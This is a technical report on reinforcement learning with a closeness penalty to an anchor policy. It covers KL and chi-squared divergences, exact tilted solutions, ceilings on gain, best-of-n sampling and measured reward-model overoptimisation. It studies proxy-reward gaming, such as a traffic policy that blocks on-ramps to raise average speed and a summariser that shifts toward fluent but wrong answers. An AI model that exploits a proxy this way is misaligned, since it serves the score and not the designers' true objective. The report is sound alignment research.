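# How much a policy can improve on the true objective while held close to an anchor policy

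## The anchor, the proxy reward and the closeness constraint

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a number called the reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that scored well. Its *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is a prompt, the action is a whole response, and the policy is the network itself, which assigns some probability to every text it could write.

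This kind of training requires a very large number of scores. The *true reward* measures what the designers want, but it may be unavailable, hard to collect, or so sparse that the policy rarely receives it. So they train on a *proxy reward*, an imperfect score that a computer can easily produce. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give an example from a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars share the road with human drivers. The true reward is the negative of all vehicles' total commute time, and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated under ordinary driving. But a policy trained on speed alone learned to block the highway's on-ramps, so highway traffic ran freely and average speed rose while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. The true reward fell from about −2,280 under human-like driving to about −57,380.

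The usual remedy is to start from a policy that already behaves acceptably and penalize the new policy for moving away from it. The starting policy is the *anchor policy*, also called the reference or base policy, and the penalty or limit is the *closeness constraint*. The proxy is most trustworthy on behaviour like the anchor's, because the designers either wrote it with such behaviour in mind or fitted it to samples of that behaviour. But a constraint that rules out blocked on-ramps also discourages any good behaviour that the anchor rarely shows. This report is about how much a policy can improve on the true objective given both effects.

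Most anchors are learned from data. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used GPT-2, a language model trained to predict web text, as its anchor, and for two writing-style tasks first trained it further on books. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) trained its anchor on summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts, a step known as supervised fine-tuning. In both projects the proxy was a reward model, a second network fitted to people's choices between competing responses. Most of the literature on anchors comes from work on this method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

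An anchor can also be a policy trained on the true reward. This is an option when the true reward is available but gives too little signal to learn from on its own, so designers add a bonus, for example for reaching unfamiliar situations. *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (2022) treats this case. The sum of task reward and bonus is the proxy, and a policy that maximises the sum may not maximise the task reward. The natural comparison is then a policy trained on the task reward alone.

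How much room an anchor leaves for improvement depends on its origin. An anchor trained by imitation puts probability on poor demonstrations as well as good ones, as Stiennon and colleagues point out, so it may be easy to improve on. An anchor trained on the true reward already has the gains that direct training could achieve, so the proxy helps only if it leads to gains that direct training missed.

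### Measuring the distance

The standard measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, describes a KL penalty towards a reference policy as the most popular form of regularisation in RLHF as of 2026. Write $\pi(y|x)$ for the trained policy's probability of response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_0(y|x)$ for the anchor's. Then

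$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)=\sum_y \pi(y|x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)}.$$

In words, it is the average log-ratio of the two probabilities over the trained policy's responses, measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. Practitioners can't sum over every possible response, so they estimate the average. They sample a response from the policy in training, add up the log-probabilities that each network gives to the response's tokens (word fragments), and subtract the anchor's total from the policy's.

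The divergence averages over the trained policy's own outputs, so it is asymmetric. Putting probability on responses the anchor rarely gives increases it a lot, while abandoning a response the anchor often gives increases it much less, because that response drops out of the average. If the trained policy gives any probability to a response that has none under the anchor, the divergence is infinite.

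The chi-squared divergence replaces the logarithm of the ratio with the ratio itself:

$$\chi^2(\pi\|\pi_0)=\sum_y \pi(y|x)\left(\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)}-1\right).$$

The KL and chi-squared divergences differ slightly for small shifts from the anchor and enormously for large ones. Suppose a policy always gives the same response. If the anchor gave that response with probability $p$, the KL divergence is $\log(1/p)$ and the chi-squared divergence is $1/p-1$. For a response that the anchor gave one time in twenty, these are 3.0 and 19. For one in a million, they are 13.8 and 999,999. A KL penalty can therefore fail to rule out a very strange response if its proxy reward is high enough. Laidlaw and colleagues note that as the log-ratio grows, the KL penalty grows linearly and the chi-squared penalty grows exponentially.

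Both formulas compare probabilities of actions, which is enough when each episode is one prompt and one response. When a policy acts many times in a row, its early actions determine which situations it meets later, and small differences add up. If an anchor makes a fatal mistake with probability 0.001 at each step and a trained policy makes one with probability 0.01, the KL divergence at each step is only 0.014 nats. Yet over 100 steps, the chance of a fatal mistake is about 10% for the anchor and 63% for the trained policy.

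The *occupancy measure* captures what the comparison of single actions misses. It records how often a policy visits each pair of state $s$ and action $a$ over a whole run:

$$\mu_\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\,\mathbf{1}\{s_t=s,\ a_t=a\}\Big].$$

Here $\gamma$, a number below 1, gives later steps less weight, and the factor $1-\gamma$ makes the frequencies add up to one. A policy's overall reward is the average per-step reward under this distribution, so two policies with the same occupancy measure get the same reward, true or proxy. Either divergence can also compare occupancy measures instead of action probabilities. Laidlaw and colleagues show why this choice matters in a simulator of insulin treatment. A policy that tends to give slightly less insulin than the anchor has similar action probabilities at each step, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside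 the healthy range. For a chatbot that answers once, the two kinds of closeness are the same.

### The penalised objective and its solution

Write $R$ for the true reward and $\tilde R$ for the proxy. Training with a KL penalty seeks the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\tilde R(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot|x)\big).$$

The penalty coefficient $\beta$ is the amount of proxy reward subtracted for each nat of distance from the anchor. Ziegler and colleagues subtract $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ from the reward model's score for each response, so a response that is ten times as likely under the policy as under the anchor loses $2.3\beta$. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) writes the coefficient as $1/\eta$, and *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) puts $1/\beta$ in front of the divergence, so a large $\beta$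 there means a loose constraint. In what follows, a larger $\beta$ always keeps the policy closer to the anchor.

Expanding the logarithm in the penalty splits it into two rewards, one for spreading probability over many responses and one for choosing responses that the anchor considers likely. Stiennon and colleagues wanted both effects. The first kept the policy exploring and discouraged it from collapsing onto a single kind of summary, and the second kept its outputs within the range that the reward model had seen. In the style tasks of Ziegler and colleagues, the penalty was also part of the goal. People judged only the style of a passage, so the proxy omitted the part of the true reward that depends on coherence and relevance, which had to come from the anchor.

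This objective has an exact solution. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximisation into a minimisation of the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_0)-\tilde R/\beta$. Now define a new distribution by reweighting the anchor,

$$\pi_\beta(y|x)=\frac{\pi_0(y|x)\,e^{\tilde R(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_0(y|x)\,e^{\tilde R(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting it shows that the quantity to minimise equals $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_\beta)-\log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions are the same. So $\pi_\beta$ is the optimum and the only one, provided that $Z$ is finite, which holds whenever the proxy has an upper bound.

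Lambert derives the formula this way. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula by calculus, using a Lagrange multiplier to keep the probabilities summing to one, and describes the result as an exponential tilting of the anchor. The formula is much older than language models. In *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, Dymetman (2026) traces it through statistical physics, where it is the Boltzmann distribution, and through control theory in the 2000s. He finds that language-model researchers largely rediscovered it.

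The tilt multiplies the odds of response $y$ over response $y'$ by $e^{(\tilde R(y)-\tilde R(y'))/\beta}$, so only differences in proxy reward matter, and a lead of $\beta$ points multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The same $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the anchor when the proxy's differences are small than when they are large. This is one reason to put reward models on a fixed scale before training; Ziegler and colleagues normalised theirs to mean 0 and variance 1 on samples from the anchor. A response with zero probability under the anchor keeps zero probability at every $\beta$. The true reward does not appear in the formula. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* writes the ideal solution in the same form as the available one, but with the true reward in the exponent instead of the proxy.

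Instead of penalising divergence, one can set a *divergence budget* $\Delta$ and maximise the expected proxy reward subject to $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)\le\Delta$. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) prove in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* that the solution is again a unique tilted anchor, with the tilt strength $1/\beta$ set so that the divergence equals $\Delta$. The penalty and the budget therefore give the same set of policies. Lowering $\beta$ from infinity to zero raises the divergence from zero to a ceiling of $\log(1/p)$, where $p$ is the anchor's total probability of the responses with the highest proxy reward. Raising the budget above this ceiling has no further effect.

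The equivalence between the penalty and the constraint holds separately for each prompt. Lee (2020), in *Advanced Policies*, derives it for a policy in a single state and shows that the distance grows, as $\beta$ falls, at a rate proportional to the variance of the score under the tilted policy. A shared $\beta$ therefore moves the policy far on prompts where the likely responses have very different scores, and hardly at all where their scores are similar. It solves the problem with a budget on the *average* divergence across prompts, whereas capping the divergence on each prompt would need a separate $\beta$ for each.

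Trained networks only approximate this solution. In a test with an automatic sentiment score as the reward, Ziegler and colleagues estimated the optimum by drawing many continuations from the anchor and reweighting them. Their policies fell well short of it after two million training episodes, but longer training closed most of the gap. They also found that runs with the same $\beta$ and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances, so for some experiments they adjusted $\beta$ during training to reach a chosen distance, such as 6 or 10 nats. Yang and colleagues still give some reason to study the tilted policy. They show that any policy that respects the budget and comes within $\epsilon$ of the best possible proxy reward must lie within $\epsilon/\beta$ nats of the tilted policy, whatever algorithm produced it. The bound weakens as $\beta$ shrinks.

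### Two yardsticks

Whether a constrained policy did well depends on what one compares it with. The plainest yardstick is *improvement over the anchor*: the policy's true reward minus the anchor's. A negative value means that the designers would have done better to keep the anchor and skip the training. Rewards have no common unit, however, and an improvement of 0.5 may be trivial in one task and everything in another. The *share of attainable gain* puts the improvement on a common scale:

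$$\text{share}=\frac{J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_0,R)}{J(\pi_R,R)-J(\pi_0,R)},$$

where $J(\cdot,R)$ is average true reward and $\pi_R$ is a policy trained directly on the true reward.

In the traffic simulator of Laidlaw and colleagues, the anchor scores −2.28 (in thousands) and a policy trained on the true reward scores −0.93, so the attainable improvement is 1.35. A policy with a KL penalty on its actions scores −1.33 at the best coefficient tried, which is an improvement of 0.95, or 70% of the attainable amount.

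The share can exceed 100%, because direct training does not always find the best policy. In a small grid world where a robot waters tomatoes, the same experiments include a constrained policy that scored 9.17, against 8.54 for training on the true reward and 5.86 for the anchor, a share of 124%. If the anchor came from training on the true reward, the denominator may be close to zero, and the share then means little. The share also cannot be computed when there is no $\pi_R$. For their language-model task, Laidlaw and colleagues used a larger reward model as a stand-in for the true reward, but a policy trained on it for long enough could exploit it too, so they reported no directly trained policy. Only the improvement is available for that task, and it was 0.44 points for the KL penalty.

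### A worked example

Suppose a summariser has three possible responses to a prompt. Response A is vague and harmless, B is accurate, and C is fluent, confident and wrong. The anchor produces them with probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. The proxy, which rewards fluency, scores them 0, 1 and 2. The true rewards are 0, 1 and −1.

The anchor's true reward is $0.25-0.05=0.20$. A policy trained directly on the true reward would always answer B and score 1, so the attainable gain is 0.80. The proxy looks reasonable because it correctly ranks B above A, and those two make up 95% of the anchor's answers.

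At $\beta=2$, the tilt multiplies A's weight by 1, B's by $e^{0.5}\approx1.649$ and C's by $e^{1}\approx2.718$. The weights become 0.700, 0.412 and 0.136, which sum to 1.248. Dividing by this sum gives probabilities of 0.561, 0.330 and 0.109. The true reward is $0.330-0.109=0.221$. The other rows are calculated the same way.

| β | A | B | C | Proxy reward | KL (nats) | Chi-squared | True reward | Share of attainable gain |
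|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| anchor | 0.700 | 0.250 | 0.050 | 0.350 | 0 | 0 | 0.200 | 0% |
| 4 | 0.634 | 0.291 | 0.075 | 0.440 | 0.012 | 0.025 | 0.216 | 2.0% |
| 2 | 0.561 | 0.330 | 0.109 | 0.548 | 0.052 | 0.123 | 0.221 | 2.7% |
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.389 | 0.211 | 0.811 | 0.252 | 0.725 | 0.177 | −2.8% |
| 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.350 | 0.517 | 1.385 | 1.106 | 4.867 | −0.167 | −46% |

The proxy reward rises with each row of the table, while the true reward rises a little and then falls, a pattern known as *overoptimisation*. The best of the four settings improves the true reward by 0.02, out of a possible 0.80. A finer search over $\beta$ hardly helps. The best value, about 2.15, gives a true reward of 0.2215, and any value below about 1.18 leaves the policy worse than the anchor.

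This happens because the proxy scores B one point above A and C one point above B, so $\beta$ sets the same multiplier for the odds of B against A and of C against B. Changing $\beta$ therefore strengthens or weakens the good departure from the anchor and the bad one together. As the departures strengthen, B at first gains more probability than C because it starts with five times as much. Once A's share has fallen enough, C also begins to grow at B's expense.

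The proxy reward, rather than the closeness constraint, limits how much the $\beta=2$ policy improves. Tilting the same anchor by the true reward, and stopping at the same distance of 0.052 nats, gives a true reward of about 0.37, an improvement nearly eight times as large. Optimizing the proxy moves some probability to the wrong response, and the penalty limits this harm only by keeping the policy close to the anchor.

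### Limits on steps and floors on performance

Two other kinds of constraint appear in the same papers, and readers easily take them for closeness to the anchor.

One kind of constraint limits the size of each training update. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm that both Ziegler and colleagues and Stiennon and colleagues used, collects a batch of responses, updates the policy on them, and clips the credit that an update can earn for moving any action's probability too far from its value when the batch was collected. Each new batch is collected with the updated policy, so the reference point changes during training. Clipping keeps the updates stable but doesn't limit how far the policy can move over many updates, which is why both groups added a penalty for moving away from a fixed anchor. Lee makes the same distinction between a penalty that is part of the objective and one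 that only controls the step, which changes how far each update goes but doesn't change the optimum.

In the three-response example, suppose that each update solves the penalised problem at a strict $\beta=4$, but with the previous policy in place of the anchor. Each update multiplies the current probabilities by $e^{\tilde R/4}$ and moves the policy by at most about 0.03 nats. After eight updates the combined factor is $e^{2\tilde R}$, so the policy is exactly the $\beta=0.5$ policy in the table, 1.1 nats from where it started, with a true reward of −0.167.

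The other kind of constraint sets a floor on performance, such as requiring the policy to score at least as well as the anchor on the true reward, regardless of how closely it resembles the anchor. In the example, a floor of 0.20 would reject the $\beta=1$ policy, which is only 0.25 nats from the anchor, and accept a policy that always answers B, which is 1.39 nats away. *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* imposes a constraint of this type, requiring the policy to score as well on the task reward as the best policy for that reward. A floor requires a way to measure the true reward during training, whereas a closeness constraint requires only the anchor's probabilities.

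## The most that a given distance from the anchor allows

Staying close to the anchor limits improvement even when the proxy equals the true reward and has no errors to exploit. The best policy at a given KL divergence is then the anchor tilted by the true reward. In the three-response example, that policy gained 0.17 at 0.052 nats, out of an attainable 0.80. Information theory gives upper bounds on such gains that hold for any training method.

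### Two ceilings on the gain

Suppose that all rewards lie in an interval of width $B$. To turn the anchor into the trained policy, one has to move some share of the probability from some responses to others. This share is the *total variation distance* between the two policies, and moving a share $t$ raises the average reward by at most $Bt$. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, $t$ is at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. Therefore

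$$J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_0,R)\;\le\;B\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)}.$$

*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* uses this form for rewards between zero and a maximum. The limit grows with the square root of the divergence, so the first small departures from the anchor can add the most reward per nat. A divergence of 0.02 nats allows a gain of up to 10% of the reward range, and doubling that limit takes four times the divergence.

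The bound becomes vacuous at 2 nats, where it allows a gain of the whole range. If the anchor's average reward is halfway up the range, this happens at 0.5 nats. The bound is also useless for a reward with no upper or lower limit. Mroueh (2024) points out in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* that most reward models have no such limits, because their last layer can output any number.

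Mroueh therefore replaces the range with a measure of how widely rewards vary under the anchor. A reward is *sub-Gaussian* with parameter $\sigma$ if its tails are no fatter than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Formally, if $m$ is the anchor's average reward, then $\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{\lambda(R-m)}]\le\lambda^2\sigma^2/2$ for every $\lambda$. The penalised objective can never exceed its value at the tilted policy, which is $\beta\log Z$. Setting $\lambda=1/\beta$ and subtracting the anchor's average gives

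$$\lambda\,\big(J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_0,R)\big)\;\le\;\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)+\tfrac12\lambda^2\sigma^2 .$$

This holds for every positive $\lambda$. Dividing by $\lambda$ and choosing $\lambda=\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}/\sigma$ gives the tightest version,

$$J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_0,R)\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)}.$$

A reward with range $B$ is sub-Gaussian with $\sigma=B/2$, which gives the Pinsker bound. If the anchor's rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the tilted policy attains the sub-Gaussian bound exactly. Its average reward rises by $\sigma^2/\beta$, and its divergence from the anchor is $\sigma^2/2\beta^2$.

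The sub-Gaussian ceiling is uninformative once $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$ exceeds the gap between the anchor's average reward and the best possible reward. For somewhat fatter tails, called sub-gamma, Mroueh proves a looser ceiling with an extra term proportional to the KL divergence. For much fatter tails, there is no ceiling. Suppose the anchor's reward exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^3$. A policy that moves 0.24% of its probability to responses worth more than a million stays within 0.1 nats of the anchor but gains more than 2,400 points. Moving less probability to even higher rewards can make the gain arbitrarily large. Limiting the chi-squared divergence would cap the gain, because that cap only requires the anchor's rewards to have finite variance, as they do here.

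These ceilings depend only on the anchor and the reward, so a better training algorithm cannot raise them. Mroueh notes that they can be higher for an anchor with a fatter upper tail of rewards, meaning one that already produces excellent responses more often.

Both ceilings are inequalities, and the gain of the penalised optimum also has an exact formula. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove that it equals

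$$\beta\,\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\beta\|\pi_0)+\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\|\pi_\beta)\big].$$

The proof starts from $\log(\pi_\beta/\pi_0) = R/\beta - \log Z$. The average of this log-ratio is the first divergence under the tilted policy and minus the second under the anchor. Subtracting the anchor average from the tilted average cancels $\log Z$, so the two divergences sum to the gain divided by $\beta$. For normally distributed rewards, the formula gives a gain of exactly $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. The square root is therefore still correct as a ceiling, though it is not a general law. Monteiro Paes and colleagues nonetheless present the result as disproving the earlier belief that gains grow as $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$.

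They also rewrite the gain as the covariance, under the anchor, between the reward and the tilting weight $e^{R/\beta}/Z$. Scoring samples from the anchor is therefore enough to estimate the best possible gain before training. The number of samples limits the distance at which this works, because reweighting $n$ samples never gives a divergence above $\log n$. Estimating the frontier at 7 nats takes at least $e^7 \approx 1{,}100$ samples per prompt.

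### The distance of best-of-n sampling

Best-of-$n$ sampling improves on the anchor without any training. It draws $n$ responses from the anchor and returns the one with the highest reward, so a larger $n$ gives both a higher reward and a greater distance. Stiennon and colleagues, and many papers since, give its KL divergence from the anchor as

$$\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The formula comes from replacing each response with its rank $u$ among the anchor's responses, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The ranks of the anchor's samples are uniform, so the highest of $n$ ranks has density $nu^{n-1}$. The divergence is the average of $\log n+(n-1)\log u$ under that density. The average of $\log u$ is $-1/n$, so the divergence is $\log n-(n-1)/n$.

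The derivation assumes that no two samples tie. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that in general the formula is only an upper bound. Its simplest counterexample is a model with two equally likely responses, one good and one bad. As $n$ grows, best-of-$n$ almost always returns the good one, and its true divergence approaches $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 3.6 nats at $n=100$ and keeps growing. Mroueh proves that the formula is exact when each response has its own reward and the rewards have a continuous, strictly increasing distribution.

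For a language model, the formula's error depends on how often samples repeat. If no response has probability above $\delta$, Beirami and colleagues show that the formula is at most $2n(n-1)\delta$ too high. This bound is negligible for most long answers. For a prompt such as "What is the capital of France?", where a few short answers have most of the probability, they found a clear error at about 20 samples. Published comparisons that use the formula therefore overstate the distance of best-of-$n$ from the anchor, and its true trade-off is at least as good as reported.

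Substituting the upper bound $\log n-(n-1)/n$ on the distance into the sub-Gaussian ceiling shows that best-of-$n$ can add at most $\sigma\sqrt{2(\log n-(n-1)/n)}$. The next table compares this limit with the actual gain, both in units of $\sigma$, when the anchor's rewards are normally distributed.

| n | KL (nats) | Ceiling on gain | Gain of best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
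| 10 | 1.40 | 1.67 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.69 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.44 | 3.24 |

Best-of-$n$ gets more than 90% of the possible gain in every row. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that with real language models, best-of-$n$ also came close to the frontier they had estimated from anchor samples, on both a safety task and a summarisation task. Larger gains need much more computation, since raising the gain from 1.54 to 3.24 takes a hundred times as many samples for each answer.

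### When an answer is either right or wrong

Many tasks in mathematics and programming have a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. The average reward is then the success rate. Every correct answer leads every incorrect one by one point, so the tilt multiplies the odds of success by $e^{1/\beta}$. If the anchor succeeds with probability $p$ and the tilted policy with probability $q$,

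$$\frac{q}{1-q}=e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, obtain this relation as a special case of a formula for policies that get several attempts at each problem. The divergence depends only on the two success rates:

$$\mathrm{KL}=q\log\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

This is also the least divergence at which any policy can reach the success rate $q$.

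| Anchor's success rate | New success rate | Odds multiplied by | β | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 99 | 0.22 | 0.64 |
| 1% | 50% | 99 | 0.22 | 1.6 |
| 1% | 99% | 9,801 | 0.11 | 4.5 |
| one in a million | 50% | 1 million | 0.072 | 6.2 |
| one in a million | 99% | 99 million | 0.054 | 13.6 |

The first two rows have the same $\beta$ and the same gain of 49 percentage points, but the second requires two and a half times as much divergence. With that $\beta$, a policy whose anchor succeeds one time in a million would succeed only about one time in ten thousand. A penalty that lets the policy master problems of medium difficulty can therefore still leave it failing almost every attempt at the hardest ones.

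Fixing the budget instead of $\beta$ shows how loose the Pinsker bound can be. At 0.1 nats, it allows a gain of at most 22 percentage points, whatever the anchor. An anchor with a 50% success rate can reach 72%, close to that limit, but one that starts at 1% can reach only 8%, and one that starts at one in a million can reach only 1.2%. At 2 nats, the bound excludes nothing, but the anchor that starts at 1% still can't get beyond 58%, and the one that starts at one in a million can't get beyond 18%.

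As $\beta$ approaches zero, the success rate approaches 100% and the divergence approaches $\log(1/p)$. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that the limit is the anchor conditioned on success, which keeps the relative probabilities of the correct answers and gives incorrect answers zero probability. The paper also proves that no other fully correct policy is as close to the anchor. We can sample from this policy directly by drawing responses from the anchor until one is correct. Beirami and colleagues find that this takes $1/p$ attempts on average.

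Practical algorithms may apply a different multiplier. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a variant of PPO, rescales each reward by the mean and spread of the rewards for the same prompt. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, proves that GRPO's success rate still converges to a value above the anchor's, and that this value depends on the anchor's rate and on $\beta$. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) derives that when each update starts from the previous policy, the log-odds of success rise by a step proportional to $1/\beta$ per update. Repeated updates can therefore raise the odds of success above the value given by the odds formula, which assumes a fixed anchor.

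### Successes that the anchor never produces

If $p=0$, the tilted policy's success rate is zero for every positive $\beta$, and any policy that ever succeeds is infinitely far from the anchor. The attainable gain is therefore zero at any finite budget, even though the Pinsker bound allows a positive gain.

Language models almost never assign a probability of exactly zero. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash* that a model's last layer gives some probability to every token, and hence to every finite response that the generation rules permit. Exact zeros arise when those rules exclude something, for example when a decoder discards unlikely tokens. Otherwise $p$ is positive, and the divergence needed to reach a high success rate grows only logarithmically as $p$ shrinks, by about 2.3 nats for each tenfold drop.

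As successes become rarer, the number of samples needed to find one grows much faster than the divergence. A policy that learns from its own attempts gets no signal until one of them succeeds, and at $p=10^{-6}$ a million attempts have only a 63% chance of including a success. At $p=10^{-12}$, the divergence needed for near-perfect success has doubled to about 27 nats, but the expected wait for the first success has grown to a trillion attempts. Removing the closeness penalty would not shorten that wait. When successes are very rare, the practical obstacle is usually finding one, and the constraint matters only if $\beta$ is too large for the policy to amplify a success once it has found one.

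*SAGE* (2026) includes a theorem that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty cannot give non-negligible probability to correct answers outside the anchor's "empirical support", roughly the answers that the anchor gives often enough to matter. The theorem can't be true of the exact optimum at every $\beta$, since $\beta=0.054$ raises a success probability of one in a million to 99%. It is much more plausible as a description of training that has to find its successes by sampling.

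Experiments by Wu and colleagues are consistent with a practical limit. They compared language models before and after reinforcement learning, drawing up to 8,192 answers to each mathematics question. Across six models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, at most 2% of the questions the trained model solved were ones its starting model never solved. Still, one of the trained models, ProRL-1.5B-v2, solved 48 questions that its starting model never solved in the samples drawn.

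Those 48 questions may have started with success rates above zero. A question with no success in 8,192 attempts could still have a success rate of 0.037%, and a policy can get from there to 50% in about 3.3 nats. Training on other questions may also have helped, because all questions share the same network weights. The estimate of $1/p$ attempts applies to a single question with no partial credit, and a network that learns a general skill from other questions can need fewer attempts.

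### Why equal distances give unequal gains

The odds formula assumes that the policy moves away from the anchor in the most efficient way. In general, the divergence of a policy with success rate $q$ has three parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)=\Big[q\log\tfrac{q}{p}+(1-q)\log\tfrac{1-q}{1-p}\Big]+q\,D_1+(1-q)\,D_0 .$$

The bracketed term is the part of the KL divergence that comes from changing the success rate. $D_1$ is the KL divergence between the two policies' distributions over correct answers, and $D_0$ is the same for incorrect answers. Both are zero at the penalised optimum. When either is positive, it uses up part of the budget without affecting the reward.

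An example of Dymetman's shows how much farther from the anchor a policy can move than its success rate requires. An anchor gives three correct answers with probabilities 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18, and two incorrect ones with probability 0.25 each. Conditioning it on success gives a policy that is $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, from the anchor. A policy that always gives the first correct answer is just as successful, but it is $\log 10$, or 2.3 nats, from the anchor. The extra 1.6 nats only remove variety. If $\beta$ is zero, the training objective does not favor either policy over the other.

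Trained networks seem to improve much less than their distance from the anchor allows. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, optimised the same reward models with PPO and with best-of-$n$, and PPO needed far more KL divergence to reach a given score. They suggest that best-of-$n$ searches close to the anchor, whereas each PPO step starts from the result of the last one, so PPO's divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps when there was no penalty. They computed the divergence of best-of-$n$ with the standard formula, which can only overstate it, so exact values could only make the contrast larger. Monteiro Paes and colleagues also found PPO and GRPO well below the frontier that best-of-$n$ approached.

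Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence is a poor way to compare the amount of optimisation across methods. They note that some changes to a policy increase the divergence without affecting the reward, while a very small change in the right place can alter behaviour substantially.

When responses are long, a policy can move far from the anchor without improving on the true objective. The divergence of a whole response is the sum of the average divergences at each token. Suppose that the first step of a solution determines whether it succeeds, and that the anchor chooses the right first step 1% of the time. A policy that chooses it half the time, and otherwise copies the anchor, is 1.6 nats away however long the solution is. Another policy might choose the first step as often as the anchor does but word its solutions slightly differently, diverging by 0.01 nats per token. Over 500 tokens,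 it moves 5 nats from the anchor and succeeds no more often.

*Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) reports evidence that real training can concentrate on such early choices. The study followed models trained on arithmetic problems with several families of valid solutions, and measured the likelihood the models assigned to 1,530 pairs of valid continuations early and late in a PPO run. The largest single drop in likelihood fell on the first number, which determines the family of solution. When the researchers inserted a minimal opening into the model's failed attempts, it reached a valid solution in 17.6% of cases. The early change closed off good solutions, so the experiment is evidence of how much a single token can matter, but not that a policy can improve a lot while moving only a little from the anchor.

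## The measured relation between distance and true reward

The ceilings on improvement assume that training maximises the true reward. If training instead maximises an imperfect proxy, overoptimisation makes the best true reward reached at each distance (the *reward-distance frontier*) rise to a peak and then fall. Theory alone cannot predict the height or position of this peak for a real proxy, so researchers have to score policies at many distances.

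Stiennon and colleagues measured an early curve of this kind using human judges. They trained summarisers with PPO against an earlier version of their reward model, at a range of penalty coefficients, and asked people to compare the results with the Reddit users' own summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, people's preferences fell further and further below the reward model's predictions, until its scores were negatively correlated with people's choices. They also ran best-of-$n$ with ROUGE, an automatic score based on the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference. Quality peaked at a smaller $n$ than with the reward models, and at a much lower level.

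### A large reward model in place of people

Every point on a human-judged curve requires many comparisons. To avoid collecting them, Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and defined its score as the true reward. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses by marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred, and trained proxy reward models on 90,000 of these labels. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The anchor was a GPT-3 model, usually with 1.2 billion parameters, fine-tuned on human demonstrations of following instructions. They then optimised against each proxy with best-of-$n$ and with PPO, mostly without a KL penalty, and recorded the gold score throughout.

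Two formulas described the gain in gold reward over the anchor as a function of $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$. The paper calls their coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$, but they are $a$ and $b$ below because $\beta$ already denotes the penalty coefficient.

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d).$$

Each method has its own $a$ and $b$. Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-$n$ law from data up to $n=1{,}000$, or about 6 nats, and it then predicted the gold scores up to $n=60{,}000$, or about 10 nats. The reinforcement-learning (RL) law has an infinite slope at $d=0$, so it cannot describe the first small steps away from the anchor, but the alternatives Gao and colleagues tried fitted and extrapolated worse.

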